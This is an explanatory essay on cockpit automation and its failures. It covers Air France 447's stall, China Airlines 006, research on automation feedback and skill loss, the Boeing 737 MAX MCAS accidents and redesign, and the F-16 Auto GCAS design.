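The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds and reject any that differs too much from the others. If the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in a second, they switch to alternate law, which has no angle-of-attack protection. They switched at 2:10:05 UTC, after one of the speeds had dropped for less than a second. All three displayed speeds were consistent again about a minute later, but the aircraft stayed in alternate law until the end of the flight.

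### From cruise to the sea

The captain had left the cockpit for his rest period eight minutes earlier. The pilot flying, in the right seat, was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. His colleague in the left seat was 37 and had 6,547. They had just turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid weather on the radar, and had warned the cabin crew to expect some turbulence.

When the autopilot disconnected, a gust rolled the aircraft to the right. The pilot flying said he had the controls and moved his sidestick left and back. In alternate law the A330 responds differently in roll, and he swung the stick almost from stop to stop to level the wings. Meanwhile the aircraft pitched up from about 2.5 to 11 degrees in ten seconds. BEA's simulation showed pitch and altitude would have changed very little if he had left the stick alone.

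By 2:10:16 the other pilot had noticed that they had lost their airspeed readings and were in alternate law. He saw that they were climbing and told the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. At cruising height an airliner has little spare thrust, so a steep climb slows it. If thrust just balances drag, an aircraft that starts at true airspeed v and climbs a height h slows to √(v² − 2gh). At 461 knots, it loses about 80 knots by climbing 3,000 feet.

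At 2:10:49 the pitch was down to about 6 degrees and the angle of attack was slightly below 5 degrees. Two seconds later the stall warning sounded, and it continued for 54 seconds. The crew set full thrust and the pilot flying kept pulling back. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

At 2:11:37 the pilot on the left took the controls. His colleague took them back almost at once without saying so. The two sidesticks on an Airbus do not move together, so neither pilot could feel the other's inputs. The captain returned five seconds later. The aircraft had stalled, though nobody in the cockpit ever said so, and was about to descend through 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees.

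The last recorded values were a ground speed of 107 knots, a descent rate of 10,912 feet per minute and a nose 16.2 degrees above the horizon. Both speeds were about 55 m/s, so the aircraft was falling along a 45-degree slope. Ignoring wind, its angle of attack, the angle between the nose and the oncoming air, was about 61 degrees. The attitude display showed a normal-looking climb, and the cockpit had no angle-of-attack gauge. The BEA later recommended that regulators consider requiring one.

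### Trim and the stall warning

The A330's automatic trim kept working after the autopilot disconnected. As the pilot flying pulled back, the tailplane moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there until impact. On an aircraft with manual trim, a pilot who lets the speed fall has to pull harder and harder to keep the nose up, and the growing force is a warning. Automatic trim removes that force, so the pilot could not feel through the stick that the system was compensating for the loss of speed. It also left the aircraft trimmed to hold its nose high.

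In normal law, nose-up trimming stops at high angles of attack. The A330 also has a separate law that turns automatic trim off in abnormal attitudes, such as a bank beyond 125 degrees. However, the computers had rejected all three sources of air data, so only inertial measurements such as bank could trigger that law. Those measurements stayed within the limits, so the law never took effect, even though the aircraft was deep in a stall.

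The stall warning had two weaknesses, both caused by its dependence on speed. Its threshold falls as the Mach number rises, and at Mach 0.8 it is only about 1.5 degrees above the normal cruising angle of attack. The warning sounded twice soon after the autopilot disconnected, for less than a second each time. BEA calculated that it should have lasted longer and then sounded again, but the blocked probes had probably made the measured Mach number so low that the threshold jumped to around 10 degrees.

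The second weakness did more harm. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the stall warning stops. This is meant to prevent false alarms when the airflow is too weak to position the sensors properly. Air France 447 stalled so deeply that its measured speeds fell below 60 knots, and the warning stopped just after the captain returned, when the crew most needed it.

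About half a minute later, the pilot flying pushed the stick forward. The angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid, and the warning started again. To a pilot relying on the warning, pushing forward would have seemed to cause a stall and pulling back to end it. This misleading pattern was also inconsistent, since two of the ten later warnings coincided with nose-up inputs.

### Why the crew did not recognise the stall

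Pilots call it mode confusion when they expect an automated system to do one thing but its current mode makes it do another. On Air France 447, a likely source of this confusion was the flight director, which draws crossbars on the attitude display to show the pilot where to steer. The bars vanished when the measured airspeeds disagreed and came back by themselves whenever two agreed. For ten seconds from 2:10:26, they were guiding the crew towards a climb of 6,000 feet per minute. During most of the long stall warning, their target was a climb of 1,400 feet per minute.

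A small label showed the mode. The procedure for unreliable airspeed required the crew to switch the flight directors off and set known values of pitch and thrust, but neither pilot called for it. Nobody can establish how far the pilot flying followed the flight directors' bars, but they certainly did not help him recognise a stall.

The shaking of the aircraft may also have misled the pilot. An aircraft shakes as it stalls because airflow separates from the wings, and vibration that was probably of this kind began at 2:10:53. But pilots also learn to associate high speed with vibration and structural damage. BEA noted that they regard overspeed as a serious danger, partly because their training emphasizes hazards that are mostly absent from modern airliners. Without a speed reading he trusted, a pilot could mistake a stall for overspeed.

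Other crews had been confused by the same fault without losing their aircraft. The sustained pull after the stall warning on Flight 447 was much less typical than the confusion. BEA compared reports from 17 similar events and found that crews rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure and that many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation. In the events it studied in detail, most pilots still held a cruise attitude or descended. On a TAM flight in 2003, both pilots pulled up at first, then pushed down hard when the stall warning sounded, and the aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its starting height.

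All three Air France pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season. The title of that exercise identified the problem, but when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, it did not indicate that unreliable airspeed was the cause.

### China Airlines 006

In 1985, the autopilot of China Airlines flight 006, a 747, spent several minutes compensating for uneven engine thrust before the aircraft went out of control and into a dive off California, from which the crew recovered. The aircraft was cruising at 41,000 feet, almost ten hours out of Taipei, when its outer right engine failed to respond to the throttle and then flamed out. The other three engines tended to turn the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers, the wing surfaces that control roll. It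 turned the control wheel to the left, up to a limit of 22.9 degrees.

NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives the recorded positions:

| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:05 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | Wings level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
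| 10:14:50 | 20° left, as the captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

For over a minute the wheel moved steadily while the bank hardly changed. During that time the aircraft slowed from 251 knots to 221. Aerodynamic force varies with the square of speed, so by the end each degree of aileron was producing about 22 per cent less force. Flying without rudder caused sideslip, which added drag. The drag slowed the aircraft further, so it needed more aileron.

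The captain was watching the airspeed and applied no rudder, although Boeing's training manual told pilots to trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred and then disconnect the autopilot. He disconnected the autopilot only to lower the nose faster, and then found himself in a steep bank he didn't understand. The aircraft entered cloud, rolled completely over and fell to about 9,500 feet before he could stabilise it. Two people were seriously injured.

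The investigators put the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments first among the causes. They listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor, and wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. This is fair to the captain, who had more than three minutes to act. But only the airspeed and the control wheel showed the problem getting worse, and pilots do not normally include the wheel in their instrument scan.

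### Too much automation or too little feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) used this accident to argue that the fault lay in poor feedback, rather than in too much automation, as critics commonly complained. He asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain still wouldn't have been flying, but the first officer would probably have mentioned that the aircraft needed more and more correction.

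Norman supported this with a fuel leak from 1987. The autopilot on a three-engined airliner was holding the wings level while one side grew lighter. The flight engineer mentioned a puzzling fuel reading, and the captain then saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. By then the tanks were about 2,000 pounds out of balance. When Norman took part in an informal simulator replay, the pilot playing the flight engineer missed the wheel's position despite having read the incident report.

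Another of his cases, which involved no automation, suggests that a silent human partner can be as dangerous as a silent machine. In 1979 the captain of a commuter aircraft became incapacitated during an approach to Cape Cod. The first officer didn't notice because this captain seldom answered him, and the aircraft crashed. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

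In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, argued that designers automate the tasks they can and leave people with the rest, including taking over when the system fails. The operator then gets little practice and has to act at the worst moment. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes her best-known line, that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder. She also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by cancelling its effects until the fault is beyond control. Two years later, China Airlines 006 closely matched this description.

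The two arguments lead to different remedies. If Norman is right, a better flow of information can make a highly automated cockpit safe. Bainbridge's argument implies that the crew would still lack practice, even with better displays. China Airlines 006 supports Norman more strongly, because one well-timed remark about the wheel might have prevented the upset. Air France 447 is harder for him to explain, because its crew had plenty of feedback, including a stall warning that lasted 54 seconds. Some of that feedback was false, and the crew didn't believe the part that was true.

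### How a system can report its effort

More feedback can also make matters worse. Norman conceded that existing systems either gave crews too little information or nagged them like a "back-seat driver". He especially criticized alarms that go off when a single value crosses a single threshold. In the Air France cockpit, the disconnection set off a "cavalry charge" alarm, the locked thrust setting triggered a chime every five seconds, and failure messages had to share seven lines on a screen. BEA's human-factors group cited research showing that people under heavy workload can fail to notice an alarm, particularly when it conflicts with what they see.

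A more selective system would report how much of its available control the automation is using. An autopilot can hold an aircraft level while using 10 per cent of that control or 90 per cent, and the difference matters to a pilot who may have to take over. On China Airlines 006, the wheel was at 31 per cent of the autopilot's limit at 10:12:30 and 87 per cent at 10:13:05. A message at 50 per cent would have appeared at least 38 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and at least 105 seconds before the captain disconnected it. He might have used that time to apply rudder.

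Brief peaks in effort during turbulence would also trigger such a message, so the software would have to respond only when the effort stays high or keeps growing. The message should also give the axis and direction, as in "holding left wheel, near limit", rather than a general caution, so that the pilot knows what to expect on taking over. Norman thought that any competent programmer could do this for a specific function, but he wrote that nobody knew how to build a system that would recognise every kind of unfamiliar trouble and raise it as naturally as a colleague would. For functions with a known limit, the simple version seems worth having before the general one exists.

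An effort display would not have helped in the first seconds of the Air France 447 emergency, because the autopilot was handling light turbulence well within its limits when it lost the data it needed. But the trim system could have alerted the crew that it was moving steadily nose-up during a stall warning or, better still, stopped moving.

### Experiments on failure and skill loss

Two accidents can't show how often automation weakens a person's response to failure. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. It ranked the automated systems by how much of the task each took over, using the four-stage model Parasuraman and colleagues proposed in 2000. It compared routine performance, workload, awareness of the situation and performance after the automation failed.

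More automation clearly improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but it worsened awareness and recovery from failure. The harm was most likely once automation went from analysing information to selecting the action. People can stop following the reasons for an action when automation selects it, but they still have to think about what to do if it only gives them an analysis. An autopilot in cruise is far past that point, since it chooses and carries out every correction.

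Later work has challenged the 2014 result. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find the expected trade-off between routine benefits and worse performance elsewhere. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. The general direction of the 2014 result remains plausible, but the dispute is a reason not to assume that the boundary holds equally for students at a computer and experienced professional crews.

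Automation affects some flying skills more than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios with different amounts of automation while the researchers graded them and asked what they were thinking about. Their instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. Performance on these mental tasks was related to how often the pilots' thoughts wandered while the automation was flying.

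The study had 16 pilots and no comparison group that had flown for years without automation, so it could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. It does suggest that if an airline only orders more hand flying on clear days, its pilots will be practising the skill that fades least. Pilots also need practice at working out which instrument is wrong, without knowing beforehand that one will fail. Air France 447 shows that they need practice at hand flying at high altitude too, because an airliner handles differently at 35,000 feet than on an approach, and the autopilot normally does nearly all the flying at that height.

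## MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX: a low-level function the pilots were not told about

The first pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX did not know about one of the functions that trimmed their aircraft, whereas the crew of Air France 447 knew that theirs trimmed itself. Boeing had added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to an existing trim system, and neither the flight manual nor the training course covered it. In October 2018 and March 2019, a false sensor reading on each of two nearly new aircraft caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

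### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX, which entered service in 2017, is the latest version of an airliner from the 1960s. Its engines are bigger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, according to The Independent. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that in Boeing's early tests, the new engines and their housings pushed the nose up at high angles of attack.

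This was a problem because certification rules require the pull on the control column to increase with the angle of attack, so that a pilot can feel a stall coming. MCAS restored that feel by turning the tailplane nose-down, which made the pilot pull harder. Unlike the A320's angle-of-attack protection, it set no limit on the angle of attack, though news reports often call it an anti-stall system.

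The danger came from MCAS activating when it shouldn't. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) states that a MAX should never reach an angle of attack high enough to need MCAS in normal flight, and that the aircraft can fly and land safely when MCAS isn't working.

### One sensor and a five-second reset

The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, describes the original design of MCAS. It activated when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack was above a threshold that varied with Mach number. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack vanes, one on each side of the nose, and two flight control computers, which alternate in running MCAS from one flight to the next. Each computer used only the vane on its own side.

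A single MCAS activation could turn the tailplane by up to 2.5 degrees of its roughly 17-degree range. On the Lion Air accident flight, the tailplane moved at about a quarter of a degree per second, so a full activation took about ten seconds. The pilot could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, and Boeing assumed that a pilot who did so would trim the aircraft completely. MCAS therefore reset after every use of the switches and activated again if the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds later.

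Because of the reset, the 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to the total movement. Suppose the trim is at 5.4 units, where one unit is a degree and zero is fully nose-down, and the pilot responds to each activation by pressing the trim switches for one second. On the Lion Air flight, the switches moved the tailplane at only about 0.2 degrees per second. The first activation lowers the trim to 2.9, and the press raises it to 3.1. After the second activation and press, the trim is at 0.8. The third activation moves it to zero, about 35 seconds after the first began.

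Pulling back on the column did not stop the movement either. On earlier 737s, pulling back cuts off nose-down trim. Pilots reach high angles of attack by pulling back, so this cutoff would have blocked MCAS every time it was needed. Boeing therefore disabled the cutoff while MCAS was active.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing first designed MCAS for fairly high speeds and limited it to moving the tailplane 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 the company decided to use it at low speeds too, to improve handling near the stall. At half the speed, a tailplane has to turn four times as far to produce the same force, and Boeing raised the limit by about that factor. The early version also acted only at a high load factor. Boeing dropped that condition because an aircraft can stall at low speed while pulling only about 1 g. After that, one faulty angle-of-attack vane was enough to set MCAS off.

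A Seattle Times article, reposted in the pilots' forum thread *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*, quotes KNKT's finding that the new limit allowed much more movement than the original safety assessment had specified. The NTSB found that pilots did retest the fault in a motion simulator after the change, and that Boeing saw no reason to change the fault's rating.

That rating was "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A "major" failure might add to the crew's workload or reduce their control of the aircraft, and is allowed to occur about once every 100,000 flight hours. AirInsight quotes a KNKT conclusion that the rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously.

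### Lion Air 610

Mechanics in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX on 28 October 2018, after two days of faulty speed and altitude readings. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error.

The stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight to Jakarta that evening. The speeds and altitudes shown on the two sides of the cockpit differed, and MCAS kept trimming the nose down. The captain cut power to the trim motor with the cutout switches beside the throttles. When he restored it, the nose-down trimming resumed almost at once, so he cut the power again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. They did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches in their fault report.

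The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft, operating as flight 610 with 189 people aboard. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted. Two minutes later the flaps were fully up, and MCAS moved the trim from 6.1 units to 3.8 in about ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps again, and MCAS could not operate while they were extended. More than two minutes later the crew retracted them, and MCAS immediately started again. The cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of the retraction. A pilot who knew what triggered MCAS could have left the flaps out and returned to the airport.

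Over the next five minutes MCAS activated 21 times, and each time the crew trimmed the nose back up. While the captain flew, the first officer searched for the unreliable-airspeed checklist and then read from it. Controllers kept giving the crew new headings. At 23:30:48 UTC the captain asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's timeline records no explanation from the captain of what he had been doing with the trim. The trim was at 5.4 units when MCAS next activated.

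| MCAS starts (UTC) | Runs for | First officer then trims nose-up for | Lowest recorded trim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 5 s | 2.9 |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 |

MCAS ran for 23 seconds across these four activations, and the first officer trimmed against it for 10 seconds. By the fourth, he was pulling on the control column with 93 pounds of force, and the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. MCAS had just activated again when the recording ended, and no one survived the crash.

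### Ethiopian 302

On 7 November the FAA ordered an emergency change to the MAX's flight manual. The new text described the repeated nose-down trim that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause. It instructed pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight.

Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people aboard. Its left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the right. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. Without the vane, a counterweight inside the sensor falls and produces a high reading.

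Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabilizer for nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of that movement. He fully countered the second activation, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. That stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim they needed to correct the imbalance. The engines were still near take-off power, and at high speed the air loads on the tail made the manual trim wheel very hard to turn.

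About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the electric switches, so someone had probably restored the power. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and the nose dropped.

Investigators disagreed about the cause. Ethiopia's final report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, attributes the crash to the repeated MCAS commands. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* says the NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and wanted the probable cause to include their inadequate use of electric trim and thrust. A recovery was probably physically possible, as the NTSB argued, but its own 2019 report gives good reasons why a crew in that cockpit might not manage one.

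### The assumption of a three-second response

According to Malaysiakini's report on KNKT's findings, Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds. On Lion Air 610, the captain asked for the flaps eight seconds after MCAS first activated, and the first opposing trim came after 11 seconds.

The higher limit made this assumption much more important, because Boeing was now relying on the pilot to respond quickly enough to limit the movement. At a quarter of a degree per second, the original 0.6-degree movement would have finished in 2.4 seconds, before the assumed pilot had responded. Repeated activations could still have added up, though more slowly. Under the 2.5-degree limit, a pilot who responds after three seconds has 0.75 degrees to correct, while one who takes 11 seconds has the full 2.5.

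Boeing also assumed that pilots would easily recognise the fault, counter it with ordinary control movements, trim away the extra force immediately and follow the procedure they had memorised. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance. The flight-test guide of the time treated heavy control forces after a failure as short-lived, because the pilot was expected to trim them out at once.

Boeing tested the assumptions in a simulator by moving the tailplane as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose dropping. The stick shaker stayed off and the instruments agreed, because Boeing was testing how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. In real flight, the faulty vane that triggered MCAS also distracted the pilots by setting off the stick shaker and making the instruments disagree.

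The trim movement was also easy to misread. Boeing expected pilots to treat continuous unwanted trim as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had a procedure, but MCAS stopped whenever the pilot trimmed and started again five seconds later. 737 pilots were also used to the trim wheel turning by itself, because an older function called speed trim often moves it during take-off and climb.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other airliner makers to redo any assessment that assumed pilots would respond promptly and correctly, and to include every alert the failure could produce. It also wanted proper methods for testing such assumptions, which a joint FAA and industry study had found lacking as early as 2002. Two recommendations called for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first, and the NTSB drew a parallel with the confusing failure messages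 on Air France 447.

The FAA also knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's certification plans properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The agency had set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that included NASA and foreign aviation authorities. Reuters quotes the panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), as concluding that the certification documents had not evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA did much of the checking, and the panel found that some of them faced "undue pressures".

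### Why the manuals left it out

Boeing argued on technical grounds that pilots did not need to know which function was moving the trim, because they would notice the movement and use the runaway-stabiliser procedure. That procedure cuts power to the trim motor whatever the source of the command. A manual that describes every piece of software also makes the important parts harder to find.

There was also a commercial reason. According to Code7700, a pilot's website, MCAS helped the MAX handle like the previous 737, which spared airlines the cost of extra pilot training. A new flight control function in the manual might have led regulators to require simulator sessions. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements about how widely MCAS operated. The group's report omitted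 MCAS, as did the manuals and courses based on that report. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022.

The technical argument had a serious gap because pilots of earlier 737s had learned that pulling back on the column stops nose-down trim, which was not always true on the MAX. Without a manual entry or training session, a pilot would discover the change only during an emergency.

A separate software mistake hid the faulty vane from the pilots. Boeing had intended every MAX to display an "AOA DISAGREE" message when the two vanes differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. The delivered software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which about 20 per cent of airlines had chosen. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020.

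Lion Air had not bought the gauge, so the crew that landed in Jakarta on 28 October had no such message to report. KNKT found that only the maintenance tasks for that message would have fixed the fault, so the mechanics, like the pilots, lacked information they needed.

### The redesign and the 2020 law

The redesigned MCAS compares the readings from the two vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight and warns the crew. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can't move the tailplane so far that the pilot is unable to control pitch with the column alone. The two flight control computers also check each other's trim commands. The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020 on condition that pilots first trained in a simulator and that the disagreement message worked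 on every aircraft.

The FAA received about 230 submissions during its consultation. Some commenters, including the British Airline Pilots Association, called for at least three sources of angle-of-attack data, so that MCAS could keep working after one failed. The FAA replied that MCAS didn't need to keep working, because the aircraft is safe without it. Others wanted a light or a voice message whenever MCAS activates. The FAA rejected this too, because a pilot close to a stall is already busy and can see and hear the trim wheel turning.

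Now that pilots learn about MCAS in training, it is sensible to alert them to its failures but not to its normal operation. The FAA's point about the trim wheel is weaker, because the wheel also turned on both accident flights and did not immediately lead either crew to the right procedure.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that operates safety-critical flight controls or changes the flight path without a command from the crew. The act also added requirements for safety assessments and human factors studies (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

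In December 2022, Congress relaxed the act's crew-alert requirements, which could have blocked two unfinished versions of the MAX. In return, every MAX must get a third source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Boeing has to pay for the changes, according to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*.

The FAA certified the smaller MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, with changes to its flight control software and crew alerts (FAA, 2026). It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October, and Ryan describes that version as the first commercial aircraft certified under the act's full requirements. Vasile (2026), in *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*, expects deliveries to begin in 2027.

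The MAX 10's approval also triggered the deadlines for the rest of the fleet in the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). From October 2027, a newly built MAX of any version needs both additions to receive an airworthiness certificate, and from October 2029, no MAX may fly without them.

The third source is "synthetic": a computer estimates the angle of attack from other measurements. With two vanes, software can detect a disagreement but can't identify which vane is wrong. A third value can help identify the faulty one, and an estimate that doesn't come from a vane should still work after a failure like the one on the Lufthansa A321, where two frozen vanes outvoted the good one. The silencing switch would have let the pilots stop the stick shaker, which ran for almost all of Lion Air 610.

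### Would better engineering have been enough?

A function's control layer is a poor guide to the harm it can do, even though pilots are commonly thought to be able to ignore low-level functions. By that view, nobody in the cockpit needed to know about MCAS, which was near the bottom of the control layers because it adjusted the trim according to a sensor reading and did not choose goals. But the original MCAS could move the tailplane all the way to its stop, a few degrees at a time. The 737's yaw damper, which steadies the nose from side to side, also works at the lowest layer, but it can move the rudder only a few degrees.

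Someone defending Boeing's decision not to tell pilots about MCAS could still argue that the mistake was bad engineering and that disclosure would have made little difference. If MCAS had used a second sensor and activated only once per event, neither aircraft would have crashed, even if no pilot had ever heard of it. The crew flying the evening before the Lion Air accident saved their aircraft without knowing what was moving the trim. Disclosure also did not prevent the crash of Ethiopian 302, although Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every MAX operator four months earlier, as the NTSB pointed out.

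This argument is mostly right about the two crashes. Disclosure would have been a poor substitute for a second sensor, and the Ethiopian accident shows how little a written warning can help once an aircraft is fast and badly out of trim. But the argument depends on designers knowing whether their engineering is good enough, and Boeing believed the original MCAS was. Disclosure helps with mistakes the designers haven't found. It could have given the Lion Air captain a reason to keep the flaps out, and the previous crew a reason to report the trim problem to the mechanics. An airline or regulator with a full description might also have asked why MCAS relied on one vane.

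A reasonable rule is that pilots should know about any function whose failure they are expected to correct. Boeing's safety assessment relied on a pilot to stop MCAS within seconds, so under this rule MCAS belonged in the manual and in simulator training. The redesigned MCAS depends much less on the pilot's reaction, but pilots receive far more training on it than they did on the original.

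## Auto GCAS: a system that takes control from the pilot to avoid the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters takes much more control than MCAS did, but pilots know about it. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g without the pilot's approval. Pilots can see on their displays that it is about to act, and they can switch it off.

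The system is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because its pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Such crashes cause 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air & Space Forces Magazine that engineers had already put six warning systems on the F-16. The accident rate per flight hour did not change. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and many warnings came so early that pilots ignored them or turned the systems off.

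### From position to pull-up

Research on Auto GCAS began in 1984. The first version used a radar altimeter to judge how close the ground was. Versions from the early 1990s onward used a digital map of ground heights, which the pilot now loads before take-off. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, and the NASA project manager Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describe how it works in flight:

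1. Satellite and inertial navigation place the aircraft over the map.
2. The software scans the terrain the aircraft could reach from its present manoeuvre. It keeps only the highest point at each distance, which turns the map into a simple side-on profile.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb. The prediction takes account of the aircraft's weight, what it is carrying and its available thrust.
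4. It compares that path with the terrain profile, leaving a margin for errors in the navigation, the map and the prediction.
5. If the recovery path is about to touch the profile, the flight controls carry out the recovery.
6. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot gets control back.

Auto GCAS takes control based on the aircraft's remaining escape path. An F-16 can dive straight at a hillside without triggering it, as long as a recovery would still clear the hill. This lets pilots fly low and attack ground targets without interference.

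### Three requirements in order

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* sets out the design requirements in order of priority. The first is to do no harm, which means the system must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or endanger either. The second is not to interfere with low flying, weapons delivery, air combat or close formation. The third is to prevent collisions, even though that is the system's purpose.

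The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction*, which describes an open-source version for light aircraft, says the first requirement "seems rather obvious", but it affects the design. Skoog's criteria allow a recovery only when there is reasonable certainty that it won't make matters worse. The software checks the integrity of its data before it commands a recovery and again before carrying it out. If the aircraft's position is doubtful, the system may therefore do nothing when the pilot needs it. That pilot is no worse off than in an F-16 without Auto GCAS, whereas a false recovery could cause a crash that would not otherwise have happened. The original MCAS would have failed this requirement because a single bad sensor could make it dangerous.

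*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks avoiding nuisance activations above saving the aircraft. One reason is that dangerous dives are rare and ordinary low flying is common. Suppose that pilots make 100,000 low passes for every one that would end in a crash, and that the system wrongly takes over in one pass out of 1,000. It would then interrupt pilots 100 times for each aircraft it had a chance to save.

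Pilots would soon stop tolerating that. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of the ground-collision systems of its time, because pilots quickly learned to ignore them. A system that could prevent 98 per cent of crashes would prevent only about 49 per cent if pilots switched it off for half of their flights. A system that could prevent 90 per cent and stayed on would prevent far more.

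This ranking makes the system less safe for an unconscious pilot, for whom an earlier recovery is always safer because it leaves more room for an error in the map or the prediction. The designers gave up some of that room so that conscious pilots would leave the system on.

### How pilots' own recoveries set the trigger

Earlier systems used height above the ground to decide when a warning was too early, but the Auto GCAS team used time. Skoog's slides define "available reaction time" as the time left before even an immediate recovery would fail to clear the ground.

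The team ran test flights in 1997, with help from Sweden, to find out how much time pilots wanted. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up by hand when they were as close as they were willing to get. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, which helped the engineers tell whether the pilots had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

According to the results, an acceptable recovery must be aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, and must start no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A gentle recovery would have to start earlier, interrupting a pilot who still had plenty of time.

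The engineers treated the 1.5 seconds as the total allowance for errors in the navigation, the terrain map and the predicted recovery. If the errors exceed it, the system has to start the recovery either early enough to annoy pilots or late enough to risk hitting the ground. Better maps and navigation therefore reduce nuisance activations as well as crashes.

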